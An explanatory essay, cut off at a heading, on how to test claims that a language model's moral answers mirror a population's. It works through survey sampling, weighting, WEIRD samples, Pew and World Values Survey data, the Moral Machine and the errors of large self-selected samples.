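# Measuring whose moral views a language model mirrors

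## What it means to say a model mirrors a population's moral views

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a passage, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Researchers now regularly put moral and political survey questions to these models and compare the answers with people's. They use these comparisons to conclude that a model mirrors Americans, or liberals, or the rich, or just "humans". Such a conclusion is a representativeness claim, meaning a claim that a model's moral answers match those of a named population, in a named sense and to a stated degree. It only describes the model, and no survey can settle the separate question of whose views a model ought to have.

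Testing such a claim requires methods from survey sampling, psychometrics (the measurement of attitudes and abilities) and cross-cultural psychology. Researchers in those fields ran into most of the difficulties long before there were language models to test.

### One question, put to a country and to a model

Suppose a polling firm asks 1,500 adults in Germany whether divorce is never, rarely, sometimes or always justifiable, and a researcher asks a model the same question. The target population is everyone the researcher wants to draw a conclusion about, in this case all adults in Germany. The sample is the 1,500 who answered. It is a probability sample if every adult had a known, non-zero chance of being selected, and an opt-in sample if people chose to take part, through a website or a paid online panel. Some kinds of people answer surveys more readily than others, so pollsters usually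 multiply each person's answer by a survey weight, which brings the influence of groups such as the young or the less educated closer to their true share of the population.

The comparison also depends on the question's exact wording, answer options and translation. One respondent might take "justifiable" to be about law and another to be about sin, in which case they would be answering different questions.

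The researcher also has to get an answer out of the model, a step called elicitation. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, divide the work into input, model, output and evaluation, and found that researchers make different choices at every stage. Some put a demographic profile into the prompt. Some record the probability the model assigns to each answer option, while others let it write freely and classify the text afterwards. Ma and colleagues warn that this variety has led to inconsistent results.

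The last two parts are the distance, a number for how far apart the two sets of answers are, and the claim, which is the conclusion stated in the abstract. A fault in any part makes the claim unreliable. If the sample is opt-in and made up of city-dwelling graduates, even a flawless distance measure only shows how close the model is to city-dwelling graduates who volunteer for surveys.

### Default, steered and predicted answers

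"The model's answer" can also mean three different things. If the researcher asks about divorce without naming a country, group or person, the reply is the model's default answer. If the prompt tells the model to answer as a 60-year-old German woman, the reply is a steered answer. If the researcher asks what share of Germans would call divorce never justifiable, the reply is a predicted answer, an estimate of other people's views.

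Much of the practical interest is in the last two. In *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models*, Simmons and Hare (2023) review attempts to use language models as stand-ins for segments of the public, which might help where surveys reach too few people in a subgroup. They trace the idea to the 1960 US presidential election, when the Simulmatics Corporation divided American voters into 480 types, pooled survey data on each, and simulated for the Kennedy campaign how opinion would shift if Kennedy changed position.

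A model can match a population's moral views with one kind of answer but not with another. The table below uses invented numbers for an invented Country A. For the default and steered rows, a hypothetical researcher asked the model the question 100 times and counted the replies. For the last row, the researcher asked the model once to estimate the shares.

| | Never justifiable | Rarely | Sometimes | Always |
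|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in Country A | 45% | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Default answer | 0% | 5% | 85% | 10% |
| Steered answer ("reply as an adult from Country A") | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Predicted answer | 48% | 28% | 15% | 9% |

This model predicts Country A's answers very well, within three percentage points on every option. Its default answers, though, differ from those of most people there. Three-quarters of adults chose "never" or "rarely", while the model did so only 5% of the time. Steering the model overcorrects, because it then gives the country's most common answer almost every time and doesn't reflect the disagreement among adults there.

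A model can accurately predict Country A's moral views and still give a different answer by default. Accurate prediction requires information about Country A, which news reports and published polls in the training text may supply. The default answer also depends on later training, such as when developers adjust the model using human ratings of its replies. Raters who prefer a tolerant answer about divorce can shift the default without changing what the model can report about Country A. Similarly, a sociologist of religion may accurately forecast a congregation's views without sharing any of them.

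Agricultural statisticians faced a version of this problem a century ago. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) describes how the US Department of Agriculture came to rely on volunteer crop reporters, following a scheme that a farming magazine had started in 1862. The department wanted people with unusually good judgment who could estimate their neighbors' yields as well as their own, so the reporters didn't need to be like other farmers. In the 1920s, after trouble with accuracy, the department began asking farmers only about their own farms, and it then mattered whether those who replied resembled the rest. A model predicting a population's answers is like the old crop reporter and should be tested for accuracy, while a model giving its default answers is like a farmer reporting on his own farm and should be tested for resemblance to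 the population.

### Three senses of "mirror"

Even when the kind of answer is fixed, "mirrors" can have three meanings. The model may agree with a group's typical answer. Its response distribution, the share of its answers that falls on each option, may match the group's. Or the model may only be closer to that group than to the others in the study. Authors easily switch between these meanings because they use the same verb for all three.

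We can compare the default answer from the table above (5% "rarely", 85% "sometimes", 10% "always") with three invented countries. The last column gives the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average movement along the scale needed to turn one response distribution into the other. Neighboring options are one step apart, so the distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to a maximum of 3.

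| | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Always | Distance from the model's default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 45% | 30% | 15% | 10% | 1.15 |
| Country B | 20% | 25% | 35% | 20% | 0.70 |
| Country C | 70% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 1.55 |

The model mirrors Country B in two senses, in that it is closest to that country and shares its most common answer, "sometimes". But the model's replies are a very poor match for how opinion there is divided, since 45% of Country B thinks divorce is never or rarely justifiable, against 5% of the replies. Even Country A, where most people disapprove of divorce, is closer to Country B (a distance of 0.65) than the model is.

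Some group in the study will always rank closest to the model, however odd the model's answers are, so the ranking alone doesn't show whether that group's answers are close to the model's.

Matching the distribution on one question is weak evidence as well. A program that chose among the four options at random would be 0.15 from Country B, much closer than the model, even though it has no views on divorce. It therefore makes sense to compare a model with random answering over many questions. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports that, of five models tested on steered answers, two were farther from human opinion than a random baseline.

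Models seem to fall short most consistently in matching the distribution of a population's answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), summarizing earlier studies, notes that models' answers are less diverse than people's, and that the problem is worst in models tuned to follow instructions. Such a model can get the typical answer right on many questions without showing how much the population's members disagree.

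### What "representative" has meant

Authors often write "representative" where others write "mirrors", but people have long used "representative" in different senses. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller examined its uses in newspapers, science and statistics in a series of papers that began in 1979. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) reports that they found six uses in the first two papers. *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response* (Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem, 2009) reports nine over the first three.

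In one of the six senses, an author calls the data representative only to praise them, without giving a reason. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard call this "the Emperor's new clothes".

"Representative" can also mean the absence of selective forces, so that nothing made some kinds of people more likely than others to end up in the sample. Schouten and colleagues connect this meaning with probability sampling. They connect quota sampling, in which interviewers fill set numbers of each kind of person, with another meaning, that the sample is a miniature of the population. The Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer wanted a miniature when he proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, and he wanted it to show variation and extreme values as well as averages.

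"Representative" can also mean typical, or even ideal, and these meanings have a more troubling history. Chasalow and Levy discuss *Middletown*, a bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, by Robert and Helen Lynd. The Lynds wanted a town as representative as possible of American life, but they chose one whose small Black and foreign-born population they themselves called unusual. They then left Black residents out of their results, and readers took the book as a portrait of the country.

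Coverage is a looser requirement that every relevant group appear in the sample, in any proportion. In the last of the six uses, an author writes "representative" as a placeholder and then replaces it with a description of how the sampling was done. Kruskal and Mosteller recommended this use.

Most of these senses of "representative" carry over to a language model. A model is typical of a group if it agrees with the group's usual answer, and a kind of miniature if it matches the distribution of responses. It offers coverage if it can be steered to produce a recognizable answer for each group.

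The absence of selective forces does not apply to a language model, because nobody drew the model's answers from the population with known selection probabilities. Chasalow and Levy cite the statistician Margaret Hogg's point that only a random sample lets one infer characteristics one cannot check from those one has checked. So if a model's answers match a country's on divorce and tax evasion, one cannot infer that they also match on euthanasia.

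Early samplers also selected people who matched the population on known characteristics and trusted that they would match on unknown ones. Chasalow and Levy give the textbook example of estimating the average length of people's right arms by choosing people with average left arms, which works because the two lengths are so closely correlated. The method caused problems when correlations were weaker. Someone who assumes that a model which matches a population on tested questions will also match it on untested ones takes the same risk, with the added risk that answers that are correlated in people may not be correlated in the model. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) gives the general rule that a sample can be representative on one parameter and not on another.

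Machine-learning researchers have added other meanings of "representative". Chasalow and Levy describe algorithms that reduce a dataset to a "representative set", meaning a subset that represents the dataset, whether or not the dataset resembles anything outside it. Other researchers call data representative when a model can learn patterns from it that generalize. Still others use the word for data with equal numbers from each group, which is not a miniature of the population if the groups differ in size.

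Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard counted how the word "representative" was used in 108 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. In 61% of the papers it meant coverage of a population's variety, and in 14% it meant a miniature with the same proportions as the population. (A paper could use more than one sense.) At ICCV, a computer vision conference, the figures were 84% and 31% of 32 papers. A pollster who reads that a dataset is representative will probably think of proportions, while its makers may have meant variety. Chasalow and Levy conclude that the word "can rarely stand alone". Anyone who calls a model's moral views representative therefore needs to specify at least whom they represent, on which questions and in which sense.

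### WEIRD samples and the word "humans"

The broadest claims are that a model's moral judgments match those of humans, with no country or party specified. The best-known objection to such claims comes from psychology. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) found in *The weirdest people in the world?* that behavioral scientists draw their participants mostly from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic (WEIRD) societies and, within those societies, disproportionately from undergraduates at American universities.

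Researchers had published findings from these samples as findings about human psychology. The abstract of *The weirdest people in the world?* points out that doing so assumes, often implicitly, either that populations vary little or that the usual subjects are as representative of the species as anyone else. The comparative evidence went against both assumptions. Experimental results varied substantially between populations, and where good cross-cultural research existed, WEIRD subjects tended to be outliers on a range of traits. Neuroanthropology's *We agree it’s WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* (2010) lists cooperation, visual perception and the sense of fairness among them. Variation alone would make an American sample a poor guide to other people. If Americans also sit toward one end of the range, the results will be biased in one direction, and a larger American sample will not reduce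 that bias.

Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, agreed that the imbalance in recruitment does serious harm. But they argued that some striking cross-cultural results, such as those from economic games, may arise because people interpret the situation differently, not because of deep psychological differences. This is a fair caution, and it also applies to moral surveys, where respondents in two countries may answer an item differently because they understood it differently. But if people elsewhere would respond differently for either reason, an American sample still cannot support claims about "humans".

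The same objection applies to comparing a model with "human" moral judgment. Suppose that the three invented countries above make up the whole world and have equal populations. A researcher who recruits only in Country B finds the model at a distance of 0.70 from "humans", while one who recruits equally in all three finds the same model at 1.10. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* notes that language models tend to align more closely with Western values, so a Western sample is likely to make a model look closer to "humans" than a worldwide sample would.

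A sample of the whole world would answer the objection about recruitment. But when countries disagree, a model could match their pooled answers without being close to the answers of any one country.

### Which populations the studies cover

In *Missing the Margins*, Sen, Lutz and colleagues (2025) give the fullest count of which groups of people this research covers. They reviewed 211 papers, available by December 1, 2024, that tested language models and included demographic groups at some stage. For each paper, they recorded the target population and whether the authors concluded that models represent it.

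| Target population | Papers | Share of papers | Papers concluding that models are representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not defined | 75 | 36% | 45% |
| United States, explicitly | 54 | 26% | 22% |
| United States, by implication | 34 | 16% | 14% |
| Other named populations | 39 | 18% | 23% |
| Global | 9 | 4% | 11% |

"By implication" means the authors never named the country but used categories such as "Native American" or "Republican". Of the 136 papers with an identifiable population, 88 were about the United States. Ma and colleagues, who looked more narrowly at studies of attitudes and values, also found that most work on models' opinions relies on American polls.

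The last column is more worrying because papers that named no population were the most likely to conclude that models represent people. Judging by the figures, these papers supply more than half of the positive conclusions in the review. The 11% for global papers represents one paper out of nine.

Many of the papers that didn't specify a population were about removing bias from models, and Sen and colleagues counted such a paper as positive if its technique worked, which is different from matching a population. So vagueness about the population may not be why these papers had positive results. The review also covers topics from medical advice to hate-speech labeling, so its percentages are not a success rate for moral questions in particular.

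Papers that found models representative were more likely to omit details about the groups they compared. Overall, 29% of papers reached a positive conclusion, 34% a mixed one and 32% a negative one. Among the positive papers, 30% gave no breakdown by group, only an overall result, compared with 10% of the negative ones. Of the papers that found models representative with respect to race, 47% did not report which racial categories they had used, compared with 9% of papers with negative conclusions. An overall score can hide a group whose views the model gets entirely wrong, and readers cannot check for this if they don't know the categories.

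Some of the disagreement in this literature arises because studies measure different things under the same name. Sen and colleagues contrast Argyle and colleagues, who concluded that a model given personas can represent the American population, with Santurkar and colleagues, whose OpinionQA study found that models reflect only certain groups. Argyle and colleagues reported tetrachoric correlations, which measure how strongly answers to pairs of two-option questions are related, while Santurkar and colleagues reported a Wasserstein distance between response distributions. The two conclusions could therefore both be correct. Differences in measurement do not explain every disagreement, however. Bisbee and colleagues used methods similar to Argyle's and came to the opposite conclusion.

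## Checking who answered the human survey

Before looking at the model's answers, it makes sense to check who answered the human survey, how they were selected and who is missing. Most large surveys publish documentation that covers this, though researchers who test language models don't always follow it.

### How people go missing

The list or area a pollster samples from may leave some people out, which is a coverage gap. The method of picking people may favor some kinds of people over others, which is a selection problem. Some of the people picked refuse to take part or never answer the phone, which is nonresponse.

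In spring 2013 the Pew Research Center asked people in 39 countries eight moral questions, and researchers still compare models with the answers. Pew's *The Global Divide on Homosexuality* (2013) lists how much of each country's population the survey covered. In Japan, Pew called only landlines, which about 86% of households had. In Indonesia it left out Papua and other remote areas, with 12% of the population, and in Pakistan it left out areas with roughly 18% because of security concerns and instability. The effect of such a gap depends on how much the missing people's views differ from those of the people covered. If 60% of Pakistanis in the covered areas disapproved of something and 80% of those elsewhere did, the survey would report 60% when the true figure was 63.6%.

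The published margin of error measures only random sampling error and doesn't allow for coverage gaps or nonresponse. It also depends on more than the number of interviews. Pew interviewed 1,000 people each in Spain and Turkey, but gives a margin of 3.1 points for Spain and 7.7 for Turkey. One reason is that Pew dialed random telephone numbers in Spain, while in Turkey interviewers visited selected places and spoke to several people in each, and neighbors tend to resemble one another. Judging by the margins, the Turkish sample is about as precise as a sample of 160 people drawn independently.

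People who take part can also skip a question. When Pew asked about homosexuality again in 2025, 14% of Indians gave no answer, compared with 1% of Americans. Analysts have to decide how to treat these blanks, and it is easy to get this wrong. The World Values Survey, another common benchmark, asks how justifiable various acts are on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("always"). *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) and *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) both replaced missing answers with zero. This lowers the averages, because every blank counts as an answer stricter than "never justifiable", although the first paper's stated reason for doing it is to keep nonresponse from influencing them. If a tenth of a country skips a question and everyone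 else averages 5, the recoded average is 4.5.

### What each kind of sample supports

A pollster with a probability sample knows each person's chance of being selected, and so can correct for unequal chances and calculate how far the result is likely to be from the true figure for the population. This justifies a statement such as "between 42% and 48% of adults in this country find divorce unacceptable", as long as coverage is good and nonresponse hasn't biased the result much.

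A quota sample matches the population on the traits that have quotas. In France in 2013, Pew dialed random phone numbers but also set quotas for gender, age and occupation. To extend the result to all French adults, we have to assume that, say, the young office workers who picked up the phone have the same moral views as those who didn't. A probability sample with many refusals needs a similar assumption, so the two kinds of sample differ partly in degree.

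An opt-in sample can show that a view exists, or that rewording a question changes participants' answers, but it can't by itself show what share of a country holds that view. If a model's answers match such a sample, any claim about the whole country needs separate evidence that the volunteers resemble everyone else.

### The human data used most

| | Recruitment | Size | Places and years | Languages |
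|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Trends Panel (Pew) | Random home addresses, by mail (random phone numbers before 2018); mostly online interviews | About 10,000 members | United States, since 2014 | English, Spanish |
| Global Attitudes Survey (Pew) | National samples, mostly by phone or face to face | 700 to 3,226 per country in 2013 | Moral questions in 39 countries in spring 2013, 25 in 2025 | Main languages of each country |
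| World Values Survey | National samples, mostly face to face | Usually 1,000 or more per country | Worldwide, since 1981 | Main languages of each country |
| European Social Survey | Random selection at every stage, no quotas | Target worth 1,500 independent interviews per country, 800 in small ones | Europe, every two years since 2002 | Every first language of at least 5% of the population |
| International Social Survey Programme | A short module added to national surveys of varying design | Usually 1,000 or more per country | Several dozen countries, yearly since 1985 | Main languages of each country |
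| Paid online panels | Volunteers, often balanced on age, sex and ethnicity | Hundreds to a few thousand | Mostly rich countries | Mostly English |
| Moral psychology websites | Anyone who visits | Up to millions | Worldwide but uneven | Varies |

The American Trends Panel, which supplies the questions in OpinionQA, is a good sample of American adults who read English or Spanish, but it is weak for small groups. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) reports that 183 Jewish Americans answered the 2025 moral question about homosexuality. After weighting, their effective sample size was 66, with a margin of error of 12.1 points. A study that ranks American religious groups by their closeness to a model could easily rank Jewish Americans wrongly on this question.

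Pew's newer international data also cover less of the world. The 2013 survey included China, Russia, Pakistan, Egypt, Jordan, Lebanon and Tunisia, but none of them is among the 25 countries surveyed in 2025. Researchers have to choose between older answers from more of the world and recent answers from less of it. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. In Poland, the share calling homosexuality morally unacceptable fell from 44% in Pew Research Center's *Morality Interactive Topline Results* (2014) to 28% in 2025, but Pew switched from face-to-face to telephone interviews in between. Some people may answer differently in person, and Pew advises caution when comparing results across such switches.

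The World Values Survey is the most common choice for worldwide comparisons of moral views, because it asks about 19 acts, from divorce to political violence. In *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, Ramezani and Xu (2023) used data from 55 countries in the survey's seventh wave, which began in 2017. That should give 1,045 combinations of country and topic, but their analysis has 1,028. The survey's files include a code for questions that were not asked in a country, so gaps like these are probably not random. The most sensitive questions seem the most likely to be missing.

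The European Social Survey has the strictest sampling rules of the group, but it covers only Europe and a few neighbors and includes few direct moral questions. The International Social Survey Programme includes more, on topics such as sex and abortion, in its modules on religion and the family. Its members are mostly richer countries, and each attaches the module to its own survey, so sample quality varies by country.

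Paid panels are cheap and fast, but even when a panel has the right shares of men and women, young and old, everyone in it has signed up to answer questions for money. Ramezani and Xu took one of their human benchmarks from 234 English speakers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Around half of them were in North America or Europe. GPT-3's moral scores correlated at 0.85 with these workers' ratings, but only at 0.41 with the country averages in the World Values Survey. The workers' sample doesn't explain the whole difference, because the questions differed too. The workers rated many acts that nearly everyone judges alike, such as killing people, while the World Values Survey asks about topics on which countries disagree.

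Websites such as YourMorals.org, where visitors fill in questionnaires and see their moral profile, attract people who are curious about morality and have time to spare. Academic networks that recruit on campus also get unrepresentative samples. The Global Study of Everyday Norms, for example, surveyed mostly students.

### How large Pew's 2013 survey was

Papers on language models sometimes describe these surveys wrongly. Ramezani and Xu wrote that 100 people from each country took part in Pew's 2013 survey and that Pew asked the questions in English. Mohammadi and colleagues repeated both claims in one of their 2025 papers, and in the other they reported about 100 respondents per country for the moral questions.

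Both statements are wrong. Pew Research Center interviewed 37,653 people in the 39 countries, from 700 each in Japan and the Czech Republic to 3,226 in China. Interviewers used English, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo in Nigeria, and seven languages in Uganda. The moral questions were not limited to a small subsample either. The Philippine news site Rappler reported that Pew asked 40,117 people in 40 countries about the eight issues. That count includes India, where Pew asked the questions the following winter. The mistake may come from Pew's results tables, where a column headed "Total" shows 100 for every country, meaning 100%.

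The correlations in these papers were calculated from Pew's data, so the misdescription doesn't affect them. But a reader who believed it would assume a margin of error of about 10 points for every country's figures, when Pew's own margins were mostly between 3 and 5.

The two 2025 papers also describe keeping only each respondent's country and moral answers, which leaves out the survey weights and could change the results. Pew interviewed a disproportionate number of city dwellers in China and Pakistan and used weights to correct for this, so unweighted averages for those two countries lean toward the views of people in cities.

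### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of human moral choices comes from a website. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course or swerve, each option killed someone, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 dilemmas, which varied in nine factors, including the victims' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The site ran in ten languages and collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues put the number of participants at over 2.3 million.

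Each factor's effect is how much more often visitors spared one kind of character than the other, averaged over everything else in the scene. The difference for age was 0.49, so visitors spared the young roughly three times out of four. They also strongly preferred to spare people over pets and more lives over fewer.

These visitors were self-selected. They had heard about the site, were interested enough to visit it, had internet access and knew one of its ten languages. After the dilemmas they could fill in a questionnaire about themselves, and 492,921 of them, about a fifth, did so. Most of these were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The sex, education and age of the other four-fifths are unknown.

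Awad and colleagues call the sample self-selected but give several reasons to take the results seriously. When they split respondents by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion, both groups always had the same preferences, though sometimes to different degrees. For example, men and women both preferred to spare women, but women did so more strongly. They also compared the American respondents with census data, found too many men and too many young people, and reweighted the responses. Nearly every preference kept its direction. Countries that differed more from the United States in the World Values Survey also tended to differ more from it in the Moral Machine (a correlation of 0.49).

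These are good reasons to trust the direction of the strong preferences, but much weaker evidence of a preference's exact strength, because even a small difference between groups changes the average when the sample has the wrong mix of people. Reweighting by age and sex also can't add the views of people who would never visit a website about driverless cars.

The worldwide averages also depend on how many respondents came from each country. The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents had between 101 and 448,125 each. Simply pooling all decisions gives the country with the most respondents more than 4,000 times the weight of the one with the fewest, regardless of their populations.

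Several studies have since put the same dilemmas to language models. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 broadly shared the visitors' preferences for people over pets and for saving more lives, though PaLM 2 and Llama 2 departed from them the most. The models also tended to be more uncompromising than people. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) extended the test to more than 50 models. Proprietary models and open ones with over 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) came relatively close to the human results, but newer versions weren't consistently closer than older ones. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin and colleagues, 2025) translated dilemmas into more than 100 languages and found that agreement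 with people varied considerably between languages. For languages spoken mainly in countries that sent few visitors, the human results in that comparison also come from few people.

"Matches human preferences" could mean several things in these studies. A model that always spared the young would match the visitors in direction, but its score for age would be 1, about twice theirs. A model could also match the strength of all nine preferences and still disagree with most visitors about particular dilemmas, because each score averages over everything else in the scene. In every case, "human" means the people who came to the site. The claim "the model ranks these nine considerations much as Moral Machine visitors did" is well supported, but extending it to humanity requires evidence that the 2.3 million visitors represent everyone else, which the size of the sample doesn't provide.

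### Why millions of answers may not help

The Moral Machine's standard error for the age preference is 0.0008, and its chart omits confidence intervals because they were too narrow to matter. This standard error measures how much the result would vary by chance, but not how far volunteers differ from everybody else.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the whole error, meaning the gap between the average in a sample and the average in the population:

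error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, across the population, between answering the survey and holding the opinion. The sampled fraction f is the share of the population that answered, and σ is the standard deviation of the opinion, which is larger the more people disagree. The formula holds for any sample, random or not, as long as the recorded answers match what people think.

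Suppose one million volunteers answer a yes-or-no moral question, the target population is the world's five billion adults, and those adults are evenly split. Then f is 0.0002, the square root is about 70.7, and σ is 0.5. If ρ is just 0.001, the error is 0.001 × 70.7 × 0.5, or about 3.5 percentage points. A random sample of 200 people has a typical error of the same size.

In this example, a correlation of 0.001 means that 214 of every million people on the "yes" side volunteered, compared with 186 of every million on the "no" side. The difference could easily be bigger for a question about religion or sex when the survey is a website in English. Doubling the number of volunteers to two million would only reduce the error to 2.5 points, because the error depends on the share of the population that answered, and that share would still be tiny.

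Random selection works because it keeps ρ extremely small. Meng shows that the typical size of ρ is then about one divided by the square root of the population, or 0.000014 for five billion people. He compares sampling to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough if the pot is well stirred, however big it is.

Using a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and reporting a vote for Donald Trump, which means Trump voters were very slightly less likely to appear in the data. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, are as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

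If the correlation were 0.001 for the Moral Machine, its 2.3 million visitors would be only as informative as about 460 randomly chosen adults. Nobody knows the real correlation, and it differs between questions, so the same visitors could be a good guide to whether people put humans before pets but a poor one to how much they care about jaywalking.

### Surveys with a known right answer

Calculating ρ requires the true population figure, which is usually unknown because it is what the survey is meant to estimate. COVID-19 vaccination was a rare exception, since health authorities counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys of American adults with the official count of people who had received a first dose.

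| | Answers | Overestimate, mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | About 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 per wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | About 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was by far the most accurate. Its confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, while those of the Household Pulse almost never did. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April 2021 the Facebook survey was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

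The organizers of all three surveys chose whom to invite instead of accepting anyone who volunteered. Facebook invited a random sample of its active users, and the Census Bureau drew households at random from its address list. But the bureau had an email address or cell phone number for only about 81% of households and couldn't contact the rest. The people who replied to these two surveys were also unusually well educated. Axios-Ipsos used a standing panel recruited by mail from a list of addresses, and the panel's operator supplied tablets and internet access to members who had none.

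Weighting by education was not enough to make a survey accurate. Adults with no more than a high school education were 39% of the population but 21% of the weighted Facebook sample, because its weights did not include education. The Household Pulse did weight by education and matched that share exactly, but its vaccination estimate was off by 14 percentage points. Within each level of education, the people who answered must have differed from those who didn't.

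A biased survey can also rank groups incorrectly. In March 2021, the two large surveys' rankings of the states by vaccination rate correlated only weakly with the official ranking (0.31 and 0.26), though the correlations had risen to 0.78 and 0.74 by May. Studies that use volunteer data to identify which country a model is closest to may have the same problem.

There is no official count of people who think divorce is wrong, so nobody can check a moral survey against one. The vaccination figures may overstate how inaccurate surveys are on moral questions, if vaccinated people were unusually willing to answer surveys about health. But moral views are tied to religion, education and trust in institutions, which plausibly also affect who answers.

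A probability sample doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Von Glasenapp (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, did a similar check on German academic surveys from 2021 and 2022. For adults under 60, the typical error across 34 surveys was 9.8 points, and 29 surveys missed the official rate by more than chance would explain. Probability surveys that combined two ways of answering, such as web and paper, did best, with a typical error of 4 points. Probability surveys conducted only by telephone or only on the web always overestimated the rate. Opt-in web surveys varied the most, and some did well, but they could be identified only by comparison with the official figures. Weighting generally made the estimates more accurate, but the 29 surveys missed the official rate even after weighting.

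## Weighting the human answers

Survey weights correct for a sample that contains too many of some kinds of people. They can move a figure by ten points or more, which is enough to turn a close match between a model and a population into a poor one. Every method of calculating them depends on an assumption about the people who didn't answer.

### Correcting for unequal chances of selection

Pollsters often deliberately interview some groups at a higher rate than others, then use design weights to correct for it. A person's design weight is one divided by their chance of selection. Suppose a pollster interviews 500 of a country's 4 million city dwellers and 500 of its 16 million villagers. Each city dweller had a 1 in 8,000 chance of selection and each villager a 1 in 32,000 chance, so a villager's answer gets four times the weight of a city dweller's. If 60% of the city dwellers and 30% of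 the villagers approve of divorce, the unweighted figure is 45% and the weighted one is 36%.

If everyone the pollster selects takes part, the pollster can use design weights without assuming anything about people's opinions. In practice many people refuse, and the weighted figure is then right only if, within the cities and within the villages, those who answered resemble those who didn't. For an opt-in sample, nobody knows the chances of selection, so design weights can't be calculated.

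### Matching known shares of the population

Post-stratification works without selection probabilities. The researcher sorts respondents into groups, called weighting cells, and looks up each cell's share of the population in a census or another reliable source. Each respondent's weight is their cell's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

Suppose 1,000 volunteers say whether they approve of divorce.

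| | Volunteers | Share of population | Weight | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 600 (60%) | 30% | 30 / 60 = 0.5 | 80% |
| Everyone else | 400 (40%) | 70% | 70 / 40 = 1.75 | 50% |

Suppose a survey samples 600 graduates, 80% of whom approve of an action, and 400 other people, 50% of whom approve. Without weights, 680 of the 1,000 people approve, or 68%. If graduates are only 30% of the population, each graduate's answer gets a weight of 0.5 and each other person's a weight of 1.75. The graduates then contribute 600 × 0.5 × 80% = 240 approvals and the others 400 × 1.75 × 50% = 350, which lowers the approval rate to 59%. A model that approves 70% of the time is 2 points from the unweighted rate but 11 points from the weighted one, so a researcher who skipped the weighting would overstate how closely the model matches the population.

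The 59% is correct only if, within each cell, the people who volunteered resemble those who didn't. Suppose 80% of the graduates who volunteered approve, but only 70% of all graduates do, and 50% of the non-graduates who volunteered approve, but only 40% of all non-graduates do. The true figure is then 49%, so the weighted one is 10 points too high. Nothing in the survey would reveal the error. Something like this probably happened in the Household Pulse survey of vaccination, which was far off even after weighting by education.

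A cell can also be too broad. In *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, Kim (2026) compared ways of estimating media use in South Korea for each combination of sex and age band. One data source was a panel of respondents that language models had simulated from invented profiles. No profile was younger than 19, so the panel's "teens" were all 19, while the real survey's teens were between 10 and 19. The panel's estimates matched real 19-year-olds far better than they matched teens in general. Giving the teen cells more weight would only have given 19-year-olds more influence.

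Weighting can't change a group's own figure if everyone in the group has the same weight. In the example, 80% of the graduates approve with or without the weights. A study comparing a model with graduates would need to weight the graduates by other traits, such as age or region.

### What weighting costs

Unequal weights make a figure less precise, because the result depends heavily on the few people with large weights. The American statistician Leslie Kish proposed a simple way to estimate the loss:

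effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the 1,000 volunteers, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (600 × 0.5² + 400 × 1.75²) = 1,000,000 / 1,375, or about 727. The weighted figure is roughly as precise as one from 727 people who all count equally, so the margin of error rises from about 3.0 points to 3.6. That increase is small compared with the 9-point error that weighting removes.

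Weighting reduces the effective sample size much more when a group is nearly absent. If only 50 of the 1,000 volunteers were non-graduates, each of them would need a weight of 14, and the effective sample size would be about 101. Pollsters often cap the largest weights for this reason, which adds a little bias but makes the estimate more stable.

Kish's effective sample size measures only the precision lost to unequal weights. Meng and Bradley calculated far smaller effective sample sizes that also include the error from who chose to answer. An effective sample size of 727 volunteers is therefore not equivalent to 727 randomly chosen people.

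### Raking, when there are too many cells

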